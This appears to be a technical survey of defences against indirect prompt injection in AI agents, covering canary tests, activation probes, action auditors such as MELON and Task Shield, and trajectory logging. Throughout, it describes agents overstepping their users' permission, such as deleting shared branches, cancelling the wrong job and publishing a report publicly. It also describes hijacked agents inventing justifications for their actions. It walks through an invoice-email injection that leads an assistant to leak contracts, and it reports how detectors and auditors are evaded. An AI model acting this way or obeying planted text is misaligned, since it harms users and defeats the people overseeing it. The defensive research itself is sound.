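In symbols, with detection model g, detection instruction s, suspect text x and key k, the test flags x when k does not appear in g(s‖x), where ‖ joins two strings. The key must be secret and random because an attacker who knew it could include it in the injection.

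Given the planted invoice email, the detection model would either repeat the key or be diverted by the request to the assistant. The method measures the text's effect on a model, so it needs no list of suspicious phrases, but the result depends on the model. If an injection works on the agent but not on the detection model, the detection model will repeat the key and the email will pass as clean. A harmless document can cause a false alarm if it keeps the detection model from repeating the key. The test also ignores the user's task, so it would treat the sentence about the accountant the same way in both cases above.

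### Probes on the agent's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as its activations or hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The agent's model already computes them, so a probe adds very little computation.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, developed a method that later researchers have reused. They ran agents through AgentDojo tasks and, just before each reply, recorded the last token's hidden state h at every layer. They labeled these states 1 if the latest tool output contained an injection and 0 if it did not. For each layer, they fit a linear probe that estimates the probability of an injection as p = σ(w·h + b). The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in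 h using learned weights w, adds a constant b, and uses σ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. The probes reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks held out of training.

A probe of this kind detects whether the agent has read an injection, not whether it will obey it. In tests on the open model Qwen3-8B, the probe correctly flagged 634 turns as containing an injection. In 47% of them, the model noted a risk in its reasoning but then took no defensive action. This is a good argument for a separate detector, because an application can act on a warning sign that the agent ignores.

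*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of reading a model's internal state and found that some detect successful attacks better than others. The study tested 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts on each of two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked.

PIShield, a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Its AUCs on Qwen and Gemma were 0.898 and 0.980 for failed attacks, but 0.637 and 0.821 for successful ones. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one, moves away from the user's instruction. It detected successful attacks better, with AUCs of 0.949 and 0.887, compared with 0.691 and 0.636 for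 failed ones.

This matters because the successful attacks are the ones a company most needs to stop. A detector that mainly recognises injections the agent would have ignored can have a high overall score and prevent little harm. Gupta and Tembey work for the security vendor Operant AI. They adapted all five methods to a common format, so their figures can't be used to rank the original products. However, the split between the two kinds of signal appeared on both models.

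Only the organization running a model can use a probe on it, because the probe reads the model's hidden states. A company that hosts an open model can train its own probe, but a customer who uses Claude or Gemini over the internet depends on the provider to run one. A web gateway or agent gateway can pass text to a small classifier or another language model, but it cannot read the hidden states of a model running elsewhere.

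### Shortcuts and unfamiliar data

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes attacks from harmless text in its training data, and this may have little to do with injections. Developers often collect the attacks from some sources and the harmless text from others, so a detector can score well by recognising the source. The usual test does not reveal this, because it holds back a random sample of the combined data, which leaves the same sources in both the training and test sets.

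*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used a stricter test. It trained probes on 17 of 18 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Across four models, the usual test gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher than the stricter one. The drop in accuracy for individual datasets ranged from 1 to 25 points. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the models' activations contain the information a probe would need to use the dataset's identity as a shortcut. A detector will not have been trained on an organisation's own email and documents, so the stricter figure is the better guide to how it will perform on them.

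Kale and Vishwanath found another shortcut in tests on AgentDojo. They built a classifier that used seven numbers, such as how many steps the agent had taken and how long the latest tool output was, but no data from inside the model and none of the words. On the standard test, it reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on, close to those of the real probes. AgentDojo places injections at predictable moments, and an injection makes the tool output longer, so position and length were almost enough to detect one.

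To see what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. They also replaced the attack with a harmless notice in the same formatting, a harmless instruction addressed to a person, or the attacker's request in plain text. They then retrained the probes, adding the moments from injection-free runs and the harmless notices to the negative examples and the plain-text attacks to the positive ones. The table gives the median share of items flagged at the default threshold across six open models.

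| Item | Familiar applications: original probe | Familiar applications: retrained | New applications: original probe | New applications: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in attack formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The original probes caught nearly every attack in the last row because they flagged almost everything. Better training data removed most of the false alarms. Harmless instructions to people remained the hardest to classify, and the retrained probes still flagged a third of them in familiar applications. In new applications, the retrained probes raised fewer false alarms but missed many more plain-text attacks.

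The threshold matters as much as the training. Kale and Vishwanath also set the threshold so that a probe flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training. The retrained probes then flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in those applications and 82% in new ones, compared with 79% and 80% for the original probes. When they set the threshold on the new application's own traffic instead, the original probes flagged 87% and the retrained probes flagged 74%.

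A simple filter that counted words in the latest tool output, trained on the improved data, also reached 87% in new applications with a threshold set this way. With a threshold carried over from the old applications, it reached only 38%. A company can calibrate the threshold using only a sample of its normal traffic, without examples of attacks. None of these tests included attackers who adjust their text to evade the detector.

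### Harmless text with suspicious words

Text classifiers can also rely too heavily on words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". A manual that tells readers to ignore a warning light, or a security bulletin that describes prompt injection, can trigger a false alarm just because of the words it uses.

Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test for false alarms, alongside their detector *InjecGuard*, since renamed PIGuard. They picked words that appear much more often in known injections than in ordinary prompts, removed those included by accident, and had a language model write harmless sentences around the rest. Because every sentence is harmless, any alarm is a false one.

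*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) shows how the number of such trigger words affects some general safety classifiers, which developers train to flag many kinds of harmful content. IBM's Granite flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%, and WildGuard's from 0.88% to 2.65%. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged nothing. A detector that never raised an alarm would also score zero, so a buyer needs each detector's recall on real injections as well.

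As with probes, the remedy is to train on harmless examples that share the attacks' surface features. For the CAPTURE detectors, the researchers put NotInject's trigger words into harmless requests about each application's subject and added these to the training data. This teaches a classifier that the words alone don't indicate an attack, but the classifier still has no information about what the user asked for.

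### Detectors in Anthropic, Google and Microsoft products

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works without asking the user to approve each action. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans file contents, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before the agent reads them. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request.

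A warning does less harm than a block when the detector is wrong. The agent still receives the file and can finish its task, whereas LlamaFirewall's travel agent would lose the whole page. But a warning only works if the agent heeds it, and the Qwen3-8B result shows that a model can recognise a risk and carry on. Anthropic therefore puts a second classifier on the agent's actions. The error rates it published for auto mode belong to that classifier, so they don't measure how many injections the probe catches. Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence that the company now runs such probes across many of its products.

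Anthropic's tests of whole systems suggest that its safeguards greatly reduce successful attacks. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026. With extended reasoning on, attacks on the browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards were tested together, so the probe's share of the improvement is unknown.

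Newer models have also become harder to deceive. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. As models improve, a detector has fewer successful attacks to prevent, while its false alarms do as much harm as before.

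Besides the injection detector in Model Armor, Google has worked on activation probes for its own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect misuse by the user, such as requests for dangerous help, rather than instructions from third parties. For either purpose, a probe is attractive because it reuses the model's own computation, which avoids running a second language model over the full text. Kale and Vishwanath report that putting probes in front of larger classifiers has cut costs more than tenfold.

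PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft connects its detector, Prompt Shields, to its security monitoring service, Defender for Cloud, so that alerts about injections can reach the staff who handle other attacks. Microsoft combines Prompt Shields with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Spotlighting raises no alerts, but it applies to all untrusted text, including injections that the detector has missed.

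## The case for checking each action against the user's task

An injection that gets past every detector usually does harm only if the agent acts on it. In the invoice example, neither opening a folder of contracts nor emailing an outside address helps to summarise invoices. A checker that compares each action with the request could stop this attack even if the planted email looks ordinary.

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) suggest checking whether an instruction serves the user's task instead of whether it is harmful. In one example, a user wants the preparation steps for a single dish on a menu, and the footer contains an instruction for agents to give recipes and costs for every dish. The instruction looks harmless, but an agent that follows it discloses information the user never requested and increases the user's bill.

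The hard part is deciding what a task calls for. A checker can use another model to judge this, score how well each instruction matches the user's request, or rerun the agent under different conditions and compare the results.

### AlignmentCheck: a second model reads the agent's messages

AlignmentCheck is an experimental part of Meta's LlamaFirewall. It uses a second, larger language model as an auditor, which reviews each action after the agent selects it:

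1. The application collects the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the newly selected action. It leaves out the tool outputs.
2. It inserts these into a fixed prompt that includes a few worked examples. The prompt asks only about the latest action.
3. The auditor describes what the agent is doing, reasons about whether this furthers the request, and answers true or false to whether the agent is pursuing an unintended goal.
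4. If the answer is true, the application halts the agent.

The auditor is prompted to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. An action related to the request passes even if it does not directly advance the request, and so does an unrelated action with no apparent effect, such as waiting.

Chennabasappa and colleagues give an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The auditor accepts the agent's fetch of the first site as a necessary step, but flags its next fetch, which is of a site the user never mentioned. The two checks took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. At that pace, a task with 18 tool calls would take roughly 20 seconds longer.

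A small auditor would be faster, but it stops too much legitimate work. On AgentDojo, versions of AlignmentCheck using Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters blocked attacks but sharply reduced utility. In another example, the 1-billion-parameter model correctly flagged a hijacked action, but its explanation described a product search instead of the action the agent had chosen, so some of its correct verdicts may be luck.

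### Task Shield: scoring each instruction

Task Shield checks the messages entering the agent's conversation as well as its actions. It keeps a list of the user's tasks and compares every other instruction with that list:

1. A language model extracts the instructions from each new message, including implied and nested ones. If the message is from the user, its instructions join the task list.
2. For an instruction e from the agent or a tool, the model gives a score c(e, t) between 0 and 1 for how much e contributes to each user task t.
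3. The shield adds the scores: C(e) = Σ c(e, t). If the total is zero, it treats the instruction as misaligned.
4. It blocks misaligned tool calls and sends the agent an explanation with a reminder of the user's tasks, so that the agent can try again. If the instruction came from a tool output, the agent receives the original output together with the warning.

Scores between 0 and 1 allow for indirect steps. If a user asks the agent to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high, although it books nothing. If the user asks it to share the project budget, searching recent files for the budget gets a medium score, because the search may fail.

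In the invoice example, the shield could flag the planted request when the email arrives and again when the assistant tries to send the message. But it flags only instructions with a total score of zero, so a request with even a weak connection to the task can pass. An attacker who guesses that the assistant is handling invoices could present the outgoing message as part of processing them.

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo using GPT-4o as both agent and shield. Under the strongest of three fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 47.69% to 2.07%. Utility under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%, since the agent more often returned to the user's task. Without an attack, utility rose from 69.07% to 73.20%, but this is four more tasks out of 97, each attempted once, and could be chance. Task Shield did worst in the banking environment, where 6.25% of attacks still succeeded.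 The researchers say the cost of the extra model calls limited them to one benchmark and one family of models, and that attackers who adapt to the shield may defeat it.

### MELON: running the agent again without the user's task

If an assistant would send the contracts to a stranger even without the employee's request, the request is probably not the reason for the action. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turn this into a test. Before a tool call runs, their system works as follows:

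1. The agent chooses its next tool calls in the normal way, using the user's request and the whole conversation.
2. In parallel, the same model receives only the tool outputs so far. A neutral prompt replaces the user's request, asking the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The system stores every tool call from this masked run in a cache.
4. It turns each tool call into a short description and uses an embedding model to represent the description as a list of numbers, or vector. It then compares each call in the original run with every call in the cache.
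5. If any pair is similar enough, the system stops the agent.

The similarity between a call c in the original run and a cached call h is the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors, φ(c)·φ(h) / (|φ(c)||φ(h)|), where φ is the embedding model. The researchers set the threshold at 0.8.

In the invoice example, the masked run omits the request for a summary of supplier invoices but keeps the planted email. If the model again tries to send mail to the outside address, that call matches the one in the original run. MELON compares only the recipients of emails, because the wording may differ between runs.

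The cache is needed because the two runs may reach the attacker's task at different times. The original run might finish the invoices first, while the masked run has no other task. Without the cache, attack success under the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 1.75%. Comparing the model's full responses instead of just the tool calls raised attack success to 17.33%.

This attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o in 51.03% of AgentDojo's pairs, and MELON reduced that to 0.95%. But MELON also reduced utility, from 80.41% to 68.04% without an attack and from 54.05% to 32.91% under this attack. Stopping the agent prevents the harm but also abandons the user's task. Repeating the user's request in the agent's prompt recovered much of the loss, bringing utility to 76.29% without an attack and 52.46% under attack, with attack success at 1.27%. MELON's second run roughly doubles the cost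 of model calls.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, since anyone who can edit the list can direct the agent. They may be right, but an employee who keeps her own to-do list in a shared document would still want the agent to work through it.

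The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 73% of them, the attacker's goal needed only a text reply, such as a recommendation for an expensive purchase, so there was no harmful tool call to match. In another 15%, the agent reused information it already had in the original run, but made new calls to fetch that information in the masked run. In the rest, the agent invented information or called tools that did not exist.

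MELON's title calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers a version that averages similarity over many masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for hijacked ones, with a threshold of 0.5. For n runs, the proof bounds each error rate at exp(−2n × 0.2²), or about 0.03% for 100 runs. The bound requires the runs to make independent errors, but they use the same model and tool outputs, so an injection that misleads one run could mislead many. An attacker could also choose text that lowers the average similarity for hijacked actions.

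### AttriGuard: keeping the task and weakening the tool outputs

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses MELON's experiment. It keeps the user's request and reruns the agent with tool outputs altered to preserve facts but neutralize any instructions. If the agent still makes the same call, the request probably explains it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard blocks it.

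If the agent were simply rerun, its actions could differ just because it took another reasonable route. AttriGuard therefore replays the original history up to the action in question, so that only the tool outputs differ. It alters these outputs to several different degrees, because a light edit may leave an instruction working and a heavy one may remove facts the task needs. When comparing actions, it allows for differences in wording but tries to detect changed arguments.

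He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. No fixed attack succeeded, utility fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. CaMeL, a defence that plans the task before the agent reads outside data, also stopped every fixed attack, but it reduced utility by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens. When the researchers adapted attacks to AttriGuard, 6.6% succeeded against Gemini 2.5. Success rates against the other defences in this test ranged from 29.5% to 82.0%. AttriGuard's developers ran these tests themselves, and they describe it as not provably robust.

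AttriGuard does not try to protect a user who lets outside text determine the whole action, as in the to-do list example, but it does cover a user who lets the text determine only part of it. If a user asks the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page may determine which of them gets the message. A message to Carol would need an additional instruction from the page, so AttriGuard should be able to detect it.

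### Same tool, different recipient

Some attacks use only tools that the task already needs. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to email the invoice summary to her accountant. The attacker would only have to change the address, and a checker that tests whether sending mail fits the task would not flag the change.

For each call, *AgentVisor* (2026) therefore checks whether the system's policy permits the tool, whether the call's goal fits the user's request and the progress so far, and whether the arguments match the people and things the user named. The last check would catch a substituted address if the employee had given the accountant's address. If she had written only "my accountant", the checker would have to find the right address elsewhere, perhaps in the mailbox the attacker can write to.

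### Combining PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck

Meta tested its two detectors separately and together on the recorded AgentDojo runs described earlier, which cover ten models and one style of attack. AlignmentCheck used Llama 4 Maverick as the auditor.

| Detectors | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
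| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped far more attacks than PromptGuard 2. But with both detectors, the agents lost about one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have completed, and AlignmentCheck accounts for nearly all of that loss.

The two detectors together also gave less protection than a buyer would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates. Of the attacks that had worked without a defence, PromptGuard 2 missed 42.7% (7.53 / 17.63) and AlignmentCheck missed 16.4% (2.89 / 17.63). If their misses were independent, both would miss about 7.0% of these attacks (0.427 × 0.164), leaving an overall success rate of about 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.75%, so their misses overlap more than they would by chance. AlignmentCheck missed about 23% of the attacks that PromptGuard 2 had missed, compared with 16% of all successful attacks. The attacks shared the same framing,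 so the overlap may come from certain attacker goals or agent models.

Meta also built a benchmark of 600 scenarios on a simulated smartphone, covering seven injection techniques and eight kinds of threat. Half of the scenarios contain attacks. Without extra training, AlignmentCheck with a large Llama model flagged over 80% of the attacks and under 4% of the harmless scenarios. With Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 83% and 2.5%. The false positive rate is lower than the loss of utility on AgentDojo would suggest, perhaps because one false alarm at any step of an AgentDojo run counted as a failed task.

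Because the detectors were tested on recordings, the results don't show how a live agent would respond to a block. It might find a safe way to finish the task, which would preserve utility, or it might attempt the attacker's task in another way. The scoring also gave full credit for alarms raised after the harmful step, although a company needs the alarm before the email is sent. The attacks were recorded before the detectors were applied, so they could not be adapted to either detector.

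### Serving the task and having permission

A request like "summarise this month's invoices" leaves out most of the steps. *AgentTracer* (2026) identifies this lack of detail as a main obstacle to checking actions against requests. Its system expands the request into a structured description of what the user has authorised, with the main operation and permitted target for each step, and compares every tool call with that description. This makes the judgement about whether an action fits the request more explicit, but the system still has to infer permissions that the user never stated.

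An action can also help with a task and still be unauthorised. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that records sound in a user's kitchen to find out which ingredients are available. This could improve its recipe suggestions, but a request for recipes does not give permission to record. A checker that tests only whether an action is related to the task might allow the recording.

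Anthropic's action classifier for Claude Code applies a stricter test. It treats whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic designed the classifier to block both actions.

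Changes of plan need the same test. Agents often have to change course when a tool fails, so a checker that rejected every unexpected step would make them of little use. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The new plan served the goal of sharing the report but would have made its contents public. The classifier blocked it and prompted the user for a decision.

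The classifier still makes many mistakes about permission. In tests Anthropic published with the original design, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

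Deliberately unclear requests may produce much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how clear the user's request was, how many things an action could affect, and how risky the setting was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (20%). The account is second-hand, and another Claude model made the initial judgements, with human verification. An end-to-end count like this would also include actions that never reach the classifier, since Claude Code allows file edits inside a project without checking them.

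### When the injection targets the auditor

An attacker can try to deceive the auditor as well as the agent. In a planted email, the attacker could ask the assistant to send a contract and claim that the user had approved sending it. Task Shield's model is exposed to such text because it reads tool outputs to find instructions in them. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge the same danger for AlignmentCheck. They reduce it by withholding tool outputs from the auditor and running PromptGuard on the rest of its input.

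| Check | User's request | Agent's own words | Tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | Yes | Yes | No |
| Task Shield | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MELON's masked run | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Code's action classifier | Yes | No | No |

The attacker's words can still reach AlignmentCheck if the agent repeats them in its reasoning. Claude Code's classifier avoids this by also removing the agent's words, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls. This reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because the arguments of a tool call can still contain text copied from an attacker.

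Meta and Anthropic disagree about whether the agent's reasoning helps in judging its actions. Meta argues that agents often state their motives openly, for example by saying that they are transferring money because a website told them to. Anthropic is concerned that an agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, perhaps by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action. He et al. also warn that a hijacked agent can invent a justification for its actions.

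An example from Meta's own benchmark supports the warning. A user asked an agent to do some shopping, but a planted line in the search results led it to list saved apartments instead. The agent wrote that the user had changed the request. AlignmentCheck flagged the action because it could compare the action with the original request, but an auditor that trusted the agent's explanation would have allowed it. In the AgentDojo example with the two websites, the agent gave no reasoning, and the tool calls were enough to detect the problem.

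Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it received the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on the set of real actions that had gone too far. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested. Anthropic chose user messages and tool calls as a compromise.

Without tool outputs, the classifier often cannot determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query result or made it up. If an employee asks an assistant to work through a to-do list, the classifier cannot confirm that a payment was on the list. Provenance graphs, which record the source of each value, are one way to restore this information.

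An application can also give the classifier some context from sources the application trusts. Anthropic gave its classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or private, after the safety firm Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports that this and other hardening reduced the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier was also tested on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

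### Action checks in Chrome, Codex and Claude Code

Google has built a similar check into Chrome's browser agent, which it calls the User Alignment Critic and describes as a separate model isolated from untrusted content. According to Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025), the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action, not the web page itself. If it finds that the action does not fit the user's goal, it prompts the planning model to revise its strategy.

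OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional Auto-review mode in which a separate model approves or denies risky actions. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, this reviewer considers the user's intent and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. OpenAI's developer documentation says the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as a command that needs access outside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex normally works. It does not check actions that Codex can already take inside the sandbox. The blogger Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that the reviewer's recall was 99.3% for prompt injections and 90.3% for agents going beyond their instructions.

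A test by the firm Trajectory Labs was less favourable to Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in August 2026, when Anthropic was making auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. The firm ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of the attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. The reviewer was associated with a reduction of about 69%, well short of what a buyer might expect from a recall of 99.3%. However, the two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

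No attack attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the action classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without it. Auto mode also includes the injection probe, so the test could not separate the classifier's effect from the probe's. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not tuned to any of the models in the results.

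Checking actions becomes harder when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions to the second, or subagent, look like a user's request to a checker. If an injection has hijacked the first agent, every step the subagent takes may fit the task it was given. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier before the handoff, while it can still compare the delegated task with what the user asked for. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full action history, in case something it read during the task diverted it.

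## The case for joining steps across a trajectory

A task check might stop the invoice assistant from emailing a stranger, but it does not identify the planted email that caused the attempt or find what else the assistant did because of it. Trajectory correlation joins events from different steps, sessions or agents and evaluates them together. It can also detect attacks in which no single step breaks a rule.

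### What the log has to contain

To join the steps of the invoice attack, a company needs a log of the employee's request, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the source of every text the assistant read. Each entry also needs identifiers for the session, user and agent, and a pointer to the step that started it.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, has been writing conventions for such logs. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a model call or a tool call. A span can include a reference to a parent span, so the spans from one task form a tree. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, for example, describes a research agent that searches documents, summarises them and hands over to a writing agent. The writing agent's calls appear below the handoff, which shows what started them.

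The table combines OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as they stood in April 2026.

| Information | What it connects | Place in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ID | Steps in one session | Required when available |
| Agent ID | Steps by one agent | Required where it applies |
| Tool call ID | A tool call and its result | Recommended if available |
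| Tool arguments and results | Values that pass from step to step | Off unless the developer turns them on |
| User | Sessions by one person | No field |
| Trust in a piece of content | An action and the untrusted text behind it | No field |

Developers can add their own fields for the last two. The conventions also provide an ID field for each document found in a document store search. That ID could identify the planted email if the application logged its mailbox search this way.

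The default settings leave out most of what an investigator would need. OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs unless the developer opts in, because they are sensitive and often large. With the defaults, the log of the invoice attack would list a mailbox search, some reading and an outgoing message, but not the recipient or any of the text. A company that turns on full recording creates a new store of confidential material that it must protect. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only references to it on the spans.

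The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still marked "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing logging software keeps its old format by default, so two agents in one company may record the same fact under different names.

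Each agent framework also needs its own logging code. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) calls this a substantial engineering effort and describes an experiment in having agents do much of it. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, developers of the Drupal website software had no common format and put session details into improvised tags, so every dashboard needed its own code to group the steps. One update introduced a tag that no existing dashboard could read.

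### Precedents in intrusion detection

Security researchers were joining harmless-looking events to detect intrusions long before agents existed. In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded the short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) that programs such as a mail server made in normal use. They treated unfamiliar sequences as possible intrusions, even if every call was ordinary.

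Later systems used provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections affected one another. *AgentTracer* cites three of these systems as related work. SLEUTH (2017) reconstructs attacks from audit logs in real time, NoDoze (2019) uses provenance to help staff sort through alerts, and UNICORN (2020) looks for intruders who stay in a network for a long time.

Provenance is harder to establish for agents. An operating system can record that a program read one file and wrote another, but a language model processes its whole input together, so any tool call could depend on anything the agent has read. A graph of all these possible links would connect the outgoing message to twenty genuine invoices as well as to the planted email. The methods below differ mainly in how they decide which links to keep.

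### Rules over sequences

The simplest method is a rule that looks for a dangerous combination of steps: the agent has read untrusted content, it has read private data, and it is about to send something outside the company. Software can apply this rule by keeping two flags for each session:

1. When a tool returns text written by an outsider, the software sets the "untrusted" flag.
2. When a tool returns private data, it sets the "private" flag.
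3. Before any call that would send information outside, it checks both flags. If both are set, it blocks the call or asks a person.

The planted email sets the first flag and the contracts set the second, so the software holds the outgoing message before any data leaves. This check does not require running a second model, and the attacker cannot override it with written instructions.

The order of the two reads should not matter. If the assistant had opened the contracts first, their text would still be in its input when it read the planted email, and it could send them in its next call. A rule that required the untrusted read to come first would miss this sequence.

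Someone has to decide which tools set the flags and which send data outside. *AgentTracer* sorts tool calls into 11 classes, such as reading, deleting or sending a resource, and these could be a basis for that decision. The sending class includes emails, web forms and bank transfers. A rule for that class would cover a new mail tool as soon as someone assigned the tool to the class.

Legitimate work often follows the same sequence as an attack. An employee may ask her assistant to check a supplier's question against the contract and reply. The assistant then reads an outsider's email, opens a private document and sends a message outside the company. Exempting known contacts would let the reply through and still stop a message to a stranger, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken over the supplier's account. The flags also stay set for the rest of the session, so an assistant that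 handles email all day would soon need approval for every outgoing message.

### The invoice attack as a graph

A provenance graph keeps track of which text led to which action, where the rule keeps only two flags. For the invoice attack, the main links are:

- The employee's request leads to the mailbox search.
- The search returns the genuine invoices and the planted email.
- The planted email leads the assistant to open the contracts folder.
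- The contracts supply the text of the outgoing message.
- The planted email supplies the recipient's address and the reason for sending.

An investigator can start from the outgoing message and work backward. Its text came from the contracts. The recipient's address is not in the contracts or the employee's request, but it is in the planted email, which came from outside the company. That email is the source of the injection, and the step that brought it into the assistant's input is the injection point. The investigator can then work forward from the email to find everything else it caused, including the assistant opening the contracts folder.

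The link from the email to the folder is easy to miss, because the assistant may open the folder without copying a word from the email. A program that follows only copied values would find where the address came from but not why the assistant opened the folder. *AgentTracer* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Instructions on the release page lead the agent to register an attacker's access key and, later, to clear its working memory. The memory-clearing call takes no arguments, so it shares no values with the earlier steps. An investigator who notices only that call needs to connect it to the key, because the key still gives the attacker access.

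### How AgentTracer rebuilds an attack chain

*AgentTracer*, published in October 2026, finds links of this sort by analysing the reasoning that many agents record before each tool call. It works after an incident and needs a suspicious tool call as its starting point:

1. An investigator supplies the suspicious call. AgentTracer finds it in the logs and selects the entries between it and the user's most recent request.
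2. A language model extracts three things from the reasoning behind each tool call: the items the agent relied on, the operation it intended, and the result it expected. AgentTracer matches these to tool calls that succeeded and drops failed ones.
3. It builds a graph that starts from the user's request. Each item that a tool returned, created or changed becomes a node, and each operation becomes an edge from the item that prompted it to the item it produced.
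4. It checks the operation, target and conditions of each edge against what the user authorised, and marks violations as misaligned.
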